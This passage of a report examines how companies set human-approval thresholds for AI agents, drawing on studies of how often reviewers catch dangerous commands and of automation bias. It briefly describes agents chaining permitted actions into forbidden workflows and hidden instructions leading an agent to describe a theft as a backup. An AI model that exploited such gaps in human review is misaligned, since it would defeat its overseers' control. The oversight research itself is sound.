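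The head of a function is also likely to know what its errors cost, and can answer for the results. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, recommends authorising each system of agents for a defined workflow and naming people responsible for it. One reason is that the same agent can pose very different risks in different settings.

The argument for setting autonomy by action is that every function does both trivial and dangerous things. All of Dayos's tickets belong to its IT department, yet they range from those the agent handles alone to those it isn't allowed to handle. A single autonomy level for the department would either make engineers approve every password reset or let the agent change security settings by itself.

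*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore recommends separate rules for classes of action, such as reading, making local changes that are easy to reverse, writing to outsiders and spending money. It also recommends that permissions specify whom an action may affect. An agent with access to a shared calendar shouldn't assume it may cancel other people's meetings.

Even a class of action such as "editing files" can be too broad for a single rule. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes software in which AI agents help scientists run large computing jobs. An agent may edit files in the scientist's working folders without asking, but it needs approval to edit files elsewhere in her home folder, because some of those files control the agent's own permissions. It must always ask before submitting a job, even if she has turned off approval for routine commands. The developers haven't yet let any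 class of action run entirely without confirmation.

The two approaches work better together. The function can supply the harm that one error does, while the action determines how many people or records the error reaches and how much of the harm is irreversible. Multiplying these gives the error cost:

error cost = harm per case × number of cases × share of the harm that nobody can undo.

Unlike the impact and autonomy scores, these are quantities that a company can estimate in dollars, numbers and percentages. Suppose the retailer's agents get 1% of actions wrong, a check costs $10 and reviewers catch 80% of errors. Prior review is then worthwhile when the error cost is above 10/(0.01 × 0.8), or $1,250. With invented figures for six actions, the results are:

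| Function and action | Harm per case | Cases | Share nobody can undo | Error cost | Review first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing: email one customer | $0.50 | 1 | 100% | $0.50 | No |
| Marketing: email every customer | $0.50 | 100,000 | 100% | $50,000 | Yes |
| Finance: record a $5,000 cost before the month closes | $5,000 | 1 | 1% | $50 | No |
| Finance: pay $5,000 to a new bank account | $5,000 | 1 | 100% | $5,000 | Yes |
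| Legal: save a draft letter in the case file | $50,000 | 1 | 1% | $500 | No |
| Legal: email the letter to the supplier | $50,000 | 1 | 100% | $50,000 | Yes |

Approval rules need to account for both the department and the action. Each department has one action that needs approval and one that doesn't, and the same action can carry different risks across departments: emailing one person is safe in marketing but not in legal.

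These numbers have to come from people with different knowledge. The finance director can estimate what a wrong payment costs, but an engineer may know better whether the payment system can recall it. Both might overlook losses to people outside the company, which someone also has to include.

Under *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents, a company starts with the purpose of the whole system and its legal obligations, then sets separate conditions for each action in a mixed workflow. A customer service agent could look up orders freely but need approval for a large refund. Technical ability, legal permission and a manager's acceptance of the remaining risk are separate requirements.

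A company can reduce the number of rules it has to maintain by setting one default limit for each class of action and letting functions adjust it where their errors have unusual consequences. With separate limits for every combination, ten functions and six classes of action would need 60 limits, and someone would have to update them whenever the software changed.

The Chinese technology company Tencent does something similar with CodeBuddy, an agent that writes software, according to IMDA. The agent may read files without asking, but it needs approval to edit them. Approval to edit lasts for only one session, while approval to run a command can last for a whole project. Users or their companies can relax the defaults for low-risk work, such as an internal documentation site, and tighten them for projects that have access to passwords or live systems. If a command looks suspicious, the agent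 must ask again, even if the user has approved similar ones.

A more serious objection is that two harmless actions can be dangerous together. Suppose the retailer lets an agent read salary records because reading changes nothing, and lets it email individual customers because one wrong email costs $0.50. The agent could then email the salary records to a customer without breaking either rule. Similarly, the sub-agents in ExxonMobil's data-repair system can do more together than any of them can do alone.

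The World Economic Forum deals with this by treating agents that work together as one system for authorisation, and by recording all the tools and data they share. The retailer could add a rule that once an agent has opened a salary record, it can't send anything outside the company without a person's approval.

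## How much human review catches

An approval rule protects a company only if the approver would notice a bad request. Most of the retailer's thresholds assume that reviewers stop 80% of errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food-aid payments, also assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors a system flags. Researchers who measure the catch rate usually find a lower one. In one large experiment, reviewers caught 13.6% of errors.

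### Dangerous commands in a software test

Software developers are among the best-studied reviewers of AI agents. Coding agents write programs and run commands on a developer's computer, and many ask permission before running a command.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on these permission prompts with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

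Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, an automated check that replaces most of the prompts, and it blocked 89% of them. The testers stopped only six commands that auto mode allowed, so adding them to the automated check would have raised the share caught to only 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product, which it made the default for many customers a week later. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. The article doesn't say how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same test. A developer protecting her own files would probably do better than 13.6%, but she would have to do almost six times as well to reach the 80% in the retailer's calculations.

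People catch far more violations when they can see what a request would do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

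Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests stopped | Good requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

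Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance, since only 20 people saw each. All four catch rates may also be higher than they would be in ordinary work, because half the requests were bad, which gave reviewers good reason to stay alert.

The best prompt caught more errors than the short one but took twice as long, so a company has to consider the catch rate and the review cost together. If the retailer's reviewer costs $60 an hour, the extra 17 seconds cost about $0.28 per request and raise the catch rate by 31 percentage points. At an error rate of 1%, the best prompt is worth using when an error costs more than about $91. If each good request that a reviewer refuses wastes $5, that threshold rises to about $185. The best prompt would still be worth using for most supplier payments, but not for a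 $12 taxi fare.

### Automation bias

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias causes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, as when an accountant approves a payment to the wrong supplier because the agent recommended it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the agent didn't flag it.

Bad advice can strongly affect even experts' judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.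 The researchers had invented the suggestions, so a real product might be wrong less often.

Removing AI advice isn't an obvious solution, because good advice helps. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. When the advice was incorrect, the professionals were less accurate than they were with no advice.

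People can also overrule an AI system often and still fail to correct its mistakes. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. Some got advice from a system designed to be fair and others from one that discriminated. The professionals followed the advice in about 55% of cases, whichever system it came from. In its account of the experiment, EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

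One cause of automation bias is the effort of checking. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they viewed AI more favourably.

Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less reason to make an effort as AI improves, so a person working with a better system can produce worse results. Suppose the retailer's agent gets 1% of payments wrong and the accountant catches 80% of the errors, leaving 0.2% of payments wrong after review. A new version gets only 0.5% wrong, but the accountant checks less carefully and catches 30% of the errors, so 0.35% of payments are wrong after review.

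Some experiments probably exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Five of the nine tested online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Three others gave experts a task from their real work, and their evidence was much weaker. The four studies that found no automation bias also gave experts tasks from their real work. An accountant who will have to explain a lost $50,000 will probably be more careful than someone paid to finish a test.

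Professionals also miss many errors when no AI is involved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes trials that counted how many major errors scientific peer reviewers found. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. Even qualified people who have been asked to look for mistakes may therefore catch only about 30% of them.

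### What happens to the thresholds at 30%

Suppose a check costs $10 and an error costs $5,000. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, review breaks even at an error rate of 10/(0.8 × 5,000), or 0.25%. If they catch 30%, it breaks even at 0.67%. A company whose reviewers catch fewer errors should therefore pay for review less often.

That doesn't mean it should let the agent do more. Suppose the department will accept an average loss of at most $20 per action, apart from the cost of checking, and the agent gets 1% of actions wrong:

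| Share of errors caught | Break-even error rate | Average loss after review | Loss plus cost of review | Highest error rate that meets the $20 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | $50.00 | $50.00 | 0.40% |
| 80% | 0.25% | $10.00 | $20.00 | 2.00% |
| 30% | 0.67% | $35.00 | $45.00 | 0.57% |
| 13.6% | 1.47% | $43.20 | $53.20 | 0.46% |

If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the department can safely delegate the action to the agent. If they catch 30%, review still saves $5 per action, but the remaining loss of $35 is well above the limit, so the department should either not let the agent take the action or reduce how much one error can cost. If they catch 13.6%, review costs more than it saves and still leaves most of the loss.

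The most dangerous case is a department that assumes human review catches 80% of errors when it catches only 30%. The department would expect to lose $10 per action but would lose $35, and it would have no reason to reconsider until the losses appeared in its accounts.

### How closely people supervise agents at work

People seem to be involved in some way in most actions by AI agents, but that is weak evidence of how many errors they catch. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, which are individual actions such as running a program or sending a message. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

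Claude assigned these labels from the context of each action. It sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so 73% is probably too high. The sample includes only Anthropic's customers, and tasks with many steps count more than short ones. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so human involvement in finance or customer service could be very different from the average.

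The same study used separate data from Claude Code to see how supervision changes with experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, this rose to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

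Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that they don't intervene much more often. Interruptions are also a poor measure of errors caught. Only 32% of them supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

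According to newer figures from Anthropic, by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. In October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps for individuals and teams. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

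Even developers who review an agent's code carefully often approve some of its actions without looking closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Reviewing code and reviewing actions catch different mistakes. For example, an agent that reads a file of passwords may leave no trace in the finished code, so a developer who studies every line could still miss it.

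The break-even rule implies that people should check more closely when errors would do more harm. But Wu and colleagues found that the 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed reported approving six of seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. These are self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, but they are a reason not to assume that high stakes make people careful.

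Frequent prompts are one reason human review misses harmful actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a user asked to approve running "setup.py" can't tell from the prompt what the script will do to her files.

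Tencent tries to address both problems in CodeBuddy. Its default permissions spare developers some of the prompts, and when the agent asks about a complicated command, it adds an explanation in plain language. In IMDA's example, the agent explains that a long line of code will make a compressed backup of a database and leave the original unchanged. But if the agent writes the explanation itself, hidden instructions could lead it to describe a theft as a backup. Hossain and colleagues avoid this by designing their prompt to use a separate record of what the agent did. IMDA doesn't report how many bad commands Tencent's developers catch.

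Many companies rely on supervision when they decide what to delegate. Workato, which sells software for connecting business systems, and Harvard Business Review surveyed more than 600 technology leaders in 2025. *‘But is that real work?’* (Kulp, 2025) reports that only 6% fully trusted agents to handle essential processes from start to finish. Another 43% trusted them only with routine tasks, 39% used them for supervised work or complex processes outside the core business, and 8% didn't trust them with business operations at all. The survey measured trust, not results. A leader who trusts an agent only under supervision is also trusting the supervisor to catch its errors, and the company may never have measured how many the supervisor catches.

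### Do the software results apply elsewhere?

Software is unusually easy to check. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a computer can test a program and reveal errors quickly, whereas a qualified practitioner has to assess legal work. The difference matters because people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes.

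The share of errors that reviewers catch depends on the task as well as the department. An accountant can compare a bank account number with the supplier's record in seconds, so she could plausibly catch nearly every mismatch. She would find it much harder to judge whether an agent has correctly valued a complicated lease. The retailer should therefore use a different catch rate for each kind of check, even within one department.

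### Testing the reviewers

The retailer could measure the accountant's catch rate most directly by adding 50 false invoices to her queue over several months and counting how many she stops. If she stops 40, her catch rate is about 80%, though with only 50 tests it could easily be anywhere from 67% to 89%. The payment system must block the false invoices even if she approves them. Anthropic's researchers also kept their test from causing real harm, by changing only the text of the prompt and never running a dangerous command.

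The planted errors should resemble the ones an agent makes, including omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the other seven were all places where he had deleted information. A test with only wrong figures would overstate how well these systems review. Human reviewers may have the same weakness, so some of the retailer's false invoices should lack a delivery note or a purchase order.

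AI reviewers also need enough time and access. In Lijo's experiment with financial briefs, a reviewer that could look up only one line of a company's accounts caught 32% of the planted errors. That was about twice the rate expected from choosing a line at random, but far below the rate the retailer assumes.

Planted errors take work to prepare, so companies also look for signs of poor review in their ordinary records. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, how quickly they respond, and whether any reviewer's decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

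Like the few changes that Garfield's lawyers make, a low override rate could mean either that the AI makes few errors or that reviewers miss them. If the accountant reviews 500 payments a month and five are wrong, she will reject four if she catches 80% of the errors, and one or two if she catches 30%. One month's figures aren't enough to tell these catch rates apart reliably. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which may be reasonable because most of those commands are probably harmless. A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers catch errors either. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, professionals often overruled the AI, but no more often when it discriminated.

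Managers should be careful not to treat a long run of approvals as evidence that an agent should be given more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to keep working rather than growing trust. For example, if an accountant stopped reading invoices in March but kept approving them, her approvals since then are no evidence of how well the agent has performed.

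Response times are most useful at the extremes. Someone who approves a 12-page contract in two seconds hasn't read it. But among people who do read, slower reviewers don't always catch more. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers who saw the rearranged evidence were faster than those who saw the log and stopped at least as many bad requests.

### Giving reviewers less to do

In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught 17% of dangerous commands before they tired and 5% afterward. A limit of 50 prompts per person would have prevented this decline, but testers would still have missed about five dangerous commands in six.

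Fewer approval prompts don't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some people reviewed every action individually. Others first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the share of excessive actions that people blocked was 20 percentage points lower. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of what the agent asked to do. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules.

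A cap can help if the company uses the time it saves to examine the riskiest requests properly. Suppose the retailer's reviewer has one hour a day for 220 requests. Going by Hossain and colleagues' results, she could read a short description of every request and catch 45% of the errors, or look at the full evidence for about half of them and catch 76% of the errors in that half. Checking a random half would catch fewer errors overall, but she would prevent more loss if the half she chose contained more than about 59% of the expected loss. For supplier payments, she could probably reach that share by starting with the largest sums and the newest bank accounts.

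The company could also ask for approval less often by having people review whole plans instead of individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste, but they suggest that people read plans. The retailer could have its accountant approve the agent's list of suppliers and amounts for the week, then let the payment system block anything that isn't on the list.

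For a few expensive decisions, the reviewer can form her own view first. *Trusting the Tool* notes that people are less likely to rely on AI uncritically when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. A recruiter could choose her own shortlist from 20 applications before seeing the software's scores. This uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save, so it suits occasional tests or a decision to release $100,000 better than 500 routine invoices.

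## Why thresholds come out inconsistent, and what reduces it

A company that has measured its reviewers can still set inconsistent thresholds. Two different thresholds are consistent if the gap between them follows from differences in error costs, review costs or catch rates. For example, the retailer checks payments but not adverts because a wrong payment costs 250 times as much as a wrong advert.

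A uniform threshold can easily be inconsistent, because errors cost different amounts in different functions. If a check costs $10 and catches 80% of errors, a company-wide rule to stop reviewing below a 0.1% error rate makes sense only if every error costs $12,500. An error in an advert costs far less than that, while an error in a payment costs more.

### The loss that a threshold implies

Anyone who sets a threshold is also putting a price on an error, whether or not she writes it down. The break-even error rate is c/(dL), so a team that stops reviewing below an error rate of p* is acting as if each error costs

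L = c/(d × p*).

Suppose the retailer's marketing team uses an agent to write adverts, and its product team uses one to write labels. In both teams, each check costs $10 and catches 80% of errors. Marketing stops reviewing when fewer than 1% of the agent's claims are false, which implies a loss of $1,250 per error. The product team stops when fewer than 0.01% are false, which implies $125,000, even though both agents could make the same false claim that a child's coat is flame-resistant.

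There may be a good reason for the gap. Marketing can withdraw an advert in a minute, but a label may be sewn into 20,000 coats that the retailer would have to recall. Or the product team's check may cost only $1, because someone compares the label with a laboratory certificate. Its threshold would then imply $12,500. Or marketing may count only refunds, while the product team also counts burns to children. In that case the teams disagree about whose losses matter, and marketing should tighten its threshold. If nobody can give a reason, at least one of the thresholds is wrong.

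An unexplained gap between two teams' error thresholds wastes money. Suppose a retailer's marketing and product teams each publish 1,000 claims a month, and a false claim costs $10,000 whichever team publishes it. Marketing's agent gets 0.9% of claims wrong, which is within that team's threshold, so nobody checks them. The product team's agent gets only 0.02% wrong, but that exceeds its team's stricter threshold, so a person checks every claim. If checking catches 80% of false claims, it prevents an average of $1,600 in losses a month. Moving the same checks to marketing would prevent $72,000 at no extra cost.

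### Are some functions more cautious than others?

*Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake* (Rabin and Bazerman, 2019) describes salespeople as often risk-seeking, because they want to book a sale even if the customer might not pay, and legal departments as typically risk-averse. It cites research by a former Harvard law student, who found that law students there were far more risk-averse than business students and became more so as their studies went on.

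Ralph Swalm's 1966 study is the best-known early study of executives' risk preferences. According to Walls, in *An Examination of Risk Propensities in an Organizational Context*, Swalm found that lower-level managers were typically more cautious than top managers, and that managers readily admitted to putting their own careers before the company's interests. Their attitudes to risk also reflected the sums they personally were used to handling more than the company's finances. An accountant who normally handles $5,000 invoices may therefore dread a $50,000 loss that the company would barely notice.

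To compare risk tolerance across professions, Walls asked 39 employees of the oil company BP Exploration what share, from 0 to 100%, the company should take in each of ten hypothetical drilling ventures, and 36 replied. Every venture was profitable on average, so choosing less than 100% meant giving up expected profit to avoid risk. The group averages imply that the largest even-odds gamble an engineer would have accepted for the company was gaining $4.6 million or losing $2.3 million. For a geoscientist, it was gaining $3.3 million or losing $1.6 million. The gap was wider among junior staff and slightly reversed among managers, though there were so few managers that the reversal could be chance.

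However, *Characterizing Risk Attitudes of Industrial Managers* (2010) describes experiments with 130 managers from 12 companies that did not show a difference between purchasing managers and those from functions such as sales, engineering and financial control. Superiors were also more risk-averse than their subordinates, the opposite of what Swalm and Walls found. These results make it unwise to assume that a finance manager is cautious because she works in finance.

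Even a real difference in attitude would explain little of the gap between the retailer's two teams. Decision analysts describe a person's caution by a sum, r, such that she would just accept an even chance of winning r or losing half of r. In the standard model, a small chance of losing L then weighs on her about as much as the same chance of losing

r × (e^(L/r) − 1).

A finance manager would need an r of about $40,000 to treat a $50,000 loss as if it were $100,000. That is cautious for someone spending a company's money, but believable. The product team's manager would need an r of about $193 to treat a $1,250 loss as if it were $125,000, which means she would turn down an even chance of winning $190 or losing $100 on the retailer's behalf. Hardly any manager is that cautious, so a hundredfold gap almost certainly has another cause.

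In *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, Smith (2004) reports a rule of thumb that sets r for a whole company at about a sixth of its equity. For a company with $60 million of equity, r would be $10 million, and a $50,000 loss would count as $50,125. Smith argues that r should be much larger than analysts usually suggest for large companies with diversified shareholders.

### How far experts differ on the same case

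Managers in the same job also disagree about what an error costs. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation like this "noise", and two of them measured it at an insurance company. Kahneman explained the method in an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). The company wrote realistic cases about insuring financial firms against fraud, and roughly 50 specialists each read a case and set a premium. The researchers then compared pairs of specialists by dividing the difference between their two premiums by the average of the two.

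*How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) reports that judgments differed by a median of 55% among underwriters, who set premiums, and 43% among claims adjusters, who decide payouts. When 828 senior executives were asked how much variation they expected in expert judgments, their median answer was 10%.

A 55% difference means that one underwriter quotes $7,250 and another $12,750. If two finance managers' estimates of the cost of a wrong payment differed that much, their break-even rates would be 0.17% and 0.10%. Half of all pairs of managers would be further apart. Ordinary noise can therefore easily double a threshold, but it would rarely multiply one by a hundred.

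Some of the variation comes from the same person judging differently on different days. A written threshold keeps those differences from affecting each payment, but it still reflects whatever the manager happened to think on the day she wrote it.

Managers may also give too little weight to how likely an error is. March and Shapira's *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* concludes that managers are quite insensitive to probability estimates. A manager who pictures losing $50,000 may require approval whether the agent gets one payment in 100 wrong or one in 10,000. At the retailer's costs, approval is worth paying for only at the higher error rate.

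The setting affects people's standards too. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) analyses answers from 170 people who rated how important accuracy was in the AI tools they used. At work, 24.1% called it extremely important, compared with 8.8% in private life. The shares who called it either very or extremely important were 67.0% and 32.9%. These standards could still be consistent, because a mistake in a client's contract usually does more harm than a bad film recommendation. The survey didn't measure how harmful errors would be or what error rate people would accept, so it can't show whether people were stricter at work because the stakes were higher or out of habit.

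### How a risk matrix puts errors in the wrong order

Many companies compare risks on a matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. In 2008, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved that such grids can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

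Suppose the retailer calls an error rate low below 1%, medium from 1% to 10%, and high above that. It calls a loss low below $1,000, medium from $1,000 to $100,000, and high above that.

| | Error rate | Loss per error | Rating | Expected loss per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier payment | 0.9% (low) | $90,000 (medium) | Low–medium | $810.00 |
| Discount code | 1.1% (medium) | $1,100 (medium) | Medium–medium | $12.10 |

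The discount code gets the higher rating, although the payment's expected loss is 67 times as large. Risks within one cell can differ even more, since the medium–medium cell covers expected losses from $10 to $10,000 per action.

A risk matrix performs worst at ranking risks when the more likely ones cause smaller losses. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's paper, points out that a random ranking can then be better than the matrix, and that this pattern is quite common. It is likely to appear when a company compares functions, because marketing errors tend to be frequent and cause small losses, while payment errors are rare and cause large ones. The matrix still ranks two risks correctly when one falls into a higher band for both likelihood and impact.

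### Do assessors agree about AI systems?

Assessors of AI systems tend to agree on narrow factual questions and disagree when they judge harm. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 18 and were within one level on 29. Most disagreements arose when a project's documents described a control but the assessors found no file proving that anyone used it. A one-level difference could decide whether a person has to approve a payment.

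In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four people classified 87 requirements of the EU's AI Act. They agreed most on duties to keep documents, with a score of 0.73 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed least on whether a requirement concerned a risk specific to AI.

Judgments about harm are the least consistent. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts assessed the safety of AI used for mental health. Their ratings of how severe the harm could be had a reliability of 0.19, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. They disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes, and their disagreement was systematic because they followed different schools of clinical thought. Three people is a tiny sample, but a company's lawyers and marketers could disagree in the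 same way if they have learned to look for different harms.

In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang (2026) asked 11 technology experts and 20 experts in law, ethics, personnel and management to rate, from 1 to 5, how serious it would be if AI failed at various work activities. On activities that four AI models had all rated the same, the two groups' averages were almost identical, at 3.62 and 3.65. On the activities where the models' ratings differed most, the technologists averaged 2.69 and the others 2.86, a much smaller gap than stereotypes about cautious lawyers would suggest.

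The managers Gao and Huang interviewed saw levels 1 to 3 as degrees of inconvenience, but regarded level 4, which meant litigation, as different in kind. A formula that treats every step as equal, as the bank scoring formula does, would misrepresent what the managers meant.

### When two departments' agents disagree

A single task may pass through two departments with different thresholds. Suppose the retailer's customer service agent may refund up to $250 without review, while the finance department uses a second agent to block refunds that look fraudulent. A customer asks for a $150 refund on a coat that arrived torn. The service agent approves it and tells her the money is on its way. The finance agent blocks the payment because she has returned two other items this year. When the payment fails, the service agent tries again, and the finance agent counts this as another suspicious claim.

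Both agents are within their limits, and each threshold may look reasonable to the department that set it. Finance bears the cost of fraud, and service deals with angry customers. If a check costs $4 and catches 80% of false claims, finance will want a person to examine any $150 refund with more than a 3.3% chance of being false. If the check also delays the refund, costing an honest customer $6, counting that loss raises the threshold to about 7.9%. If service ignored fraud, it would never hold a refund.

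The retailer needs one threshold for the whole refund, and one manager who is responsible for both the false claims it pays and the honest ones it delays. If the finance agent also checks the claim before the service agent replies, the retailer won't make the customer a promise and then break it.

### When the model changes

A threshold that was right when a manager set it can be wrong six months later if the agent's error rate has changed. The retailer's $2,500 approval limit for payments is based on an agent that gets 0.5% of them wrong. If a new model gets only 0.1% wrong, the limit should rise to $12,500, and until it does, the accountant will waste time reviewing payments between the two figures. If the new model gets 2% wrong, the limit should fall to $625.

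A newer model may be better overall but worse at one task, and companies also switch to cheaper models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused repeat charges that the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid, so a retailer that switched between them and kept the same limits would be relying on evidence about a different model.

Other inputs also go out of date. Reviewers get tired or busier, fraudsters learn what the agent lets through, and a court ruling can make an error more expensive. Sometimes the company updates the limit but not the agent, as happened when an agent passed the $45,000 consulting invoice under an old procedure.

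One solution is to store each limit with an expiry date and the evidence behind it, including the model version and the measured error rate. When the model changes, the agent would go back to having its actions reviewed in advance until it passed a new test. The retailer could run the new model on 600 old invoices that people have already checked and have a result the same day, though old invoices won't include new kinds of fraud.

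### What makes thresholds more consistent

The easiest remedy is probably to state error costs in dollars. A common loss scale avoids the problems with matrices and requires departments to say whose losses they have counted. The estimates will still be rough. Two managers whose estimates differ by 55% of their average might put the same error at $7,250 and $12,750. The company should keep the dollar estimates rather than sort them into bands, because a boundary at $10,000 would make the managers seem further apart than they are.

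Having two people estimate the loss without seeing each other's figures, then averaging the two, reduces the remaining noise. If their errors are random and independent, averaging two estimates reduces the typical error by about 30%, and averaging four halves it. Averaging helps much less when people disagree on principle. For the mental health experts, combining all three severity ratings raised reliability only from 0.19 to 0.41. If one manager says $1,250 and another says $125,000, they should find out why before anyone averages their figures.

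Shared reference cases give assessors something to compare a new case with. The retailer could write up ten past errors and their actual consequences, such as a duplicate payment that took three weeks to recover. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people rated security threats to a payment system for AI agents after practising on two examples. In 111 of 120 ratings, their answers produced the same severity band as the original assessor's. The examples may not fully explain this agreement, because everyone practised on them, which left no comparison group. The rating method may also have helped, because raters answered 21 narrow questions about each threat and the researchers calculated the band from the answers, instead of asking raters to choose one.

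*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) reports a study of 78 employees at a company with more than 100,000 staff, who used an online tool to classify AI systems under the EU AI Act. The employees struggled with the legal definitions and with working out what the Act covers, and clear explanations and practical examples helped. A list of cases therefore needs reasons as well as answers, or assessors won't know which features of a case matter.

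A committee with members from several functions can settle disputes that better estimates can't, such as who should own the refund threshold. The consultancy Bain recommends an AI council that includes legal and risk managers, and a risk specialist who joins each project at the design stage. If control staff see a project only when it needs final approval, Bain argues, they have little reason to be anything but cautious. This fits the earlier point that compliance staff expect more blame for a missed criminal than for wasted work. But committees are slow, so they should leave individual payments to the rule. Members also tend to follow whoever speaks first, so they should write down their own estimates before the meeting.

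All these remedies improve estimates made in advance. A company can also start with tight limits and loosen them as evidence accumulates. Zheng and colleagues designed ExxonMobil's levels so reviewers could raise or lower an agent's autonomy in steps.

The same approach could work in medicine. Suppose a clinic lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions, only from a short list of skin treatments, without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

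The implied-loss test shows the assumption behind such a schedule. If the first 100 prescriptions contain no errors, the error rate is probably below 3%. Suppose a physician's check costs $20 and catches 80% of errors. Even if the true rate is 3%, ending prior approval then makes sense as long as a wrong prescription costs less than about $830. After 500 error-free prescriptions, that limit rises to about $4,200. A wrong acne cream will probably cost less than either amount, but a wrong dose of a blood thinner could cost far more, so a sensible schedule for blood thinners would require many more patients at each stage.

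A schedule based on a measured record also needs a rule for lowering limits. If the retailer's agent makes two wrong payments in a week, its limit should fall automatically, so that the reduction doesn't depend on a manager admitting she raised it too soon.

### Who should set the limits?

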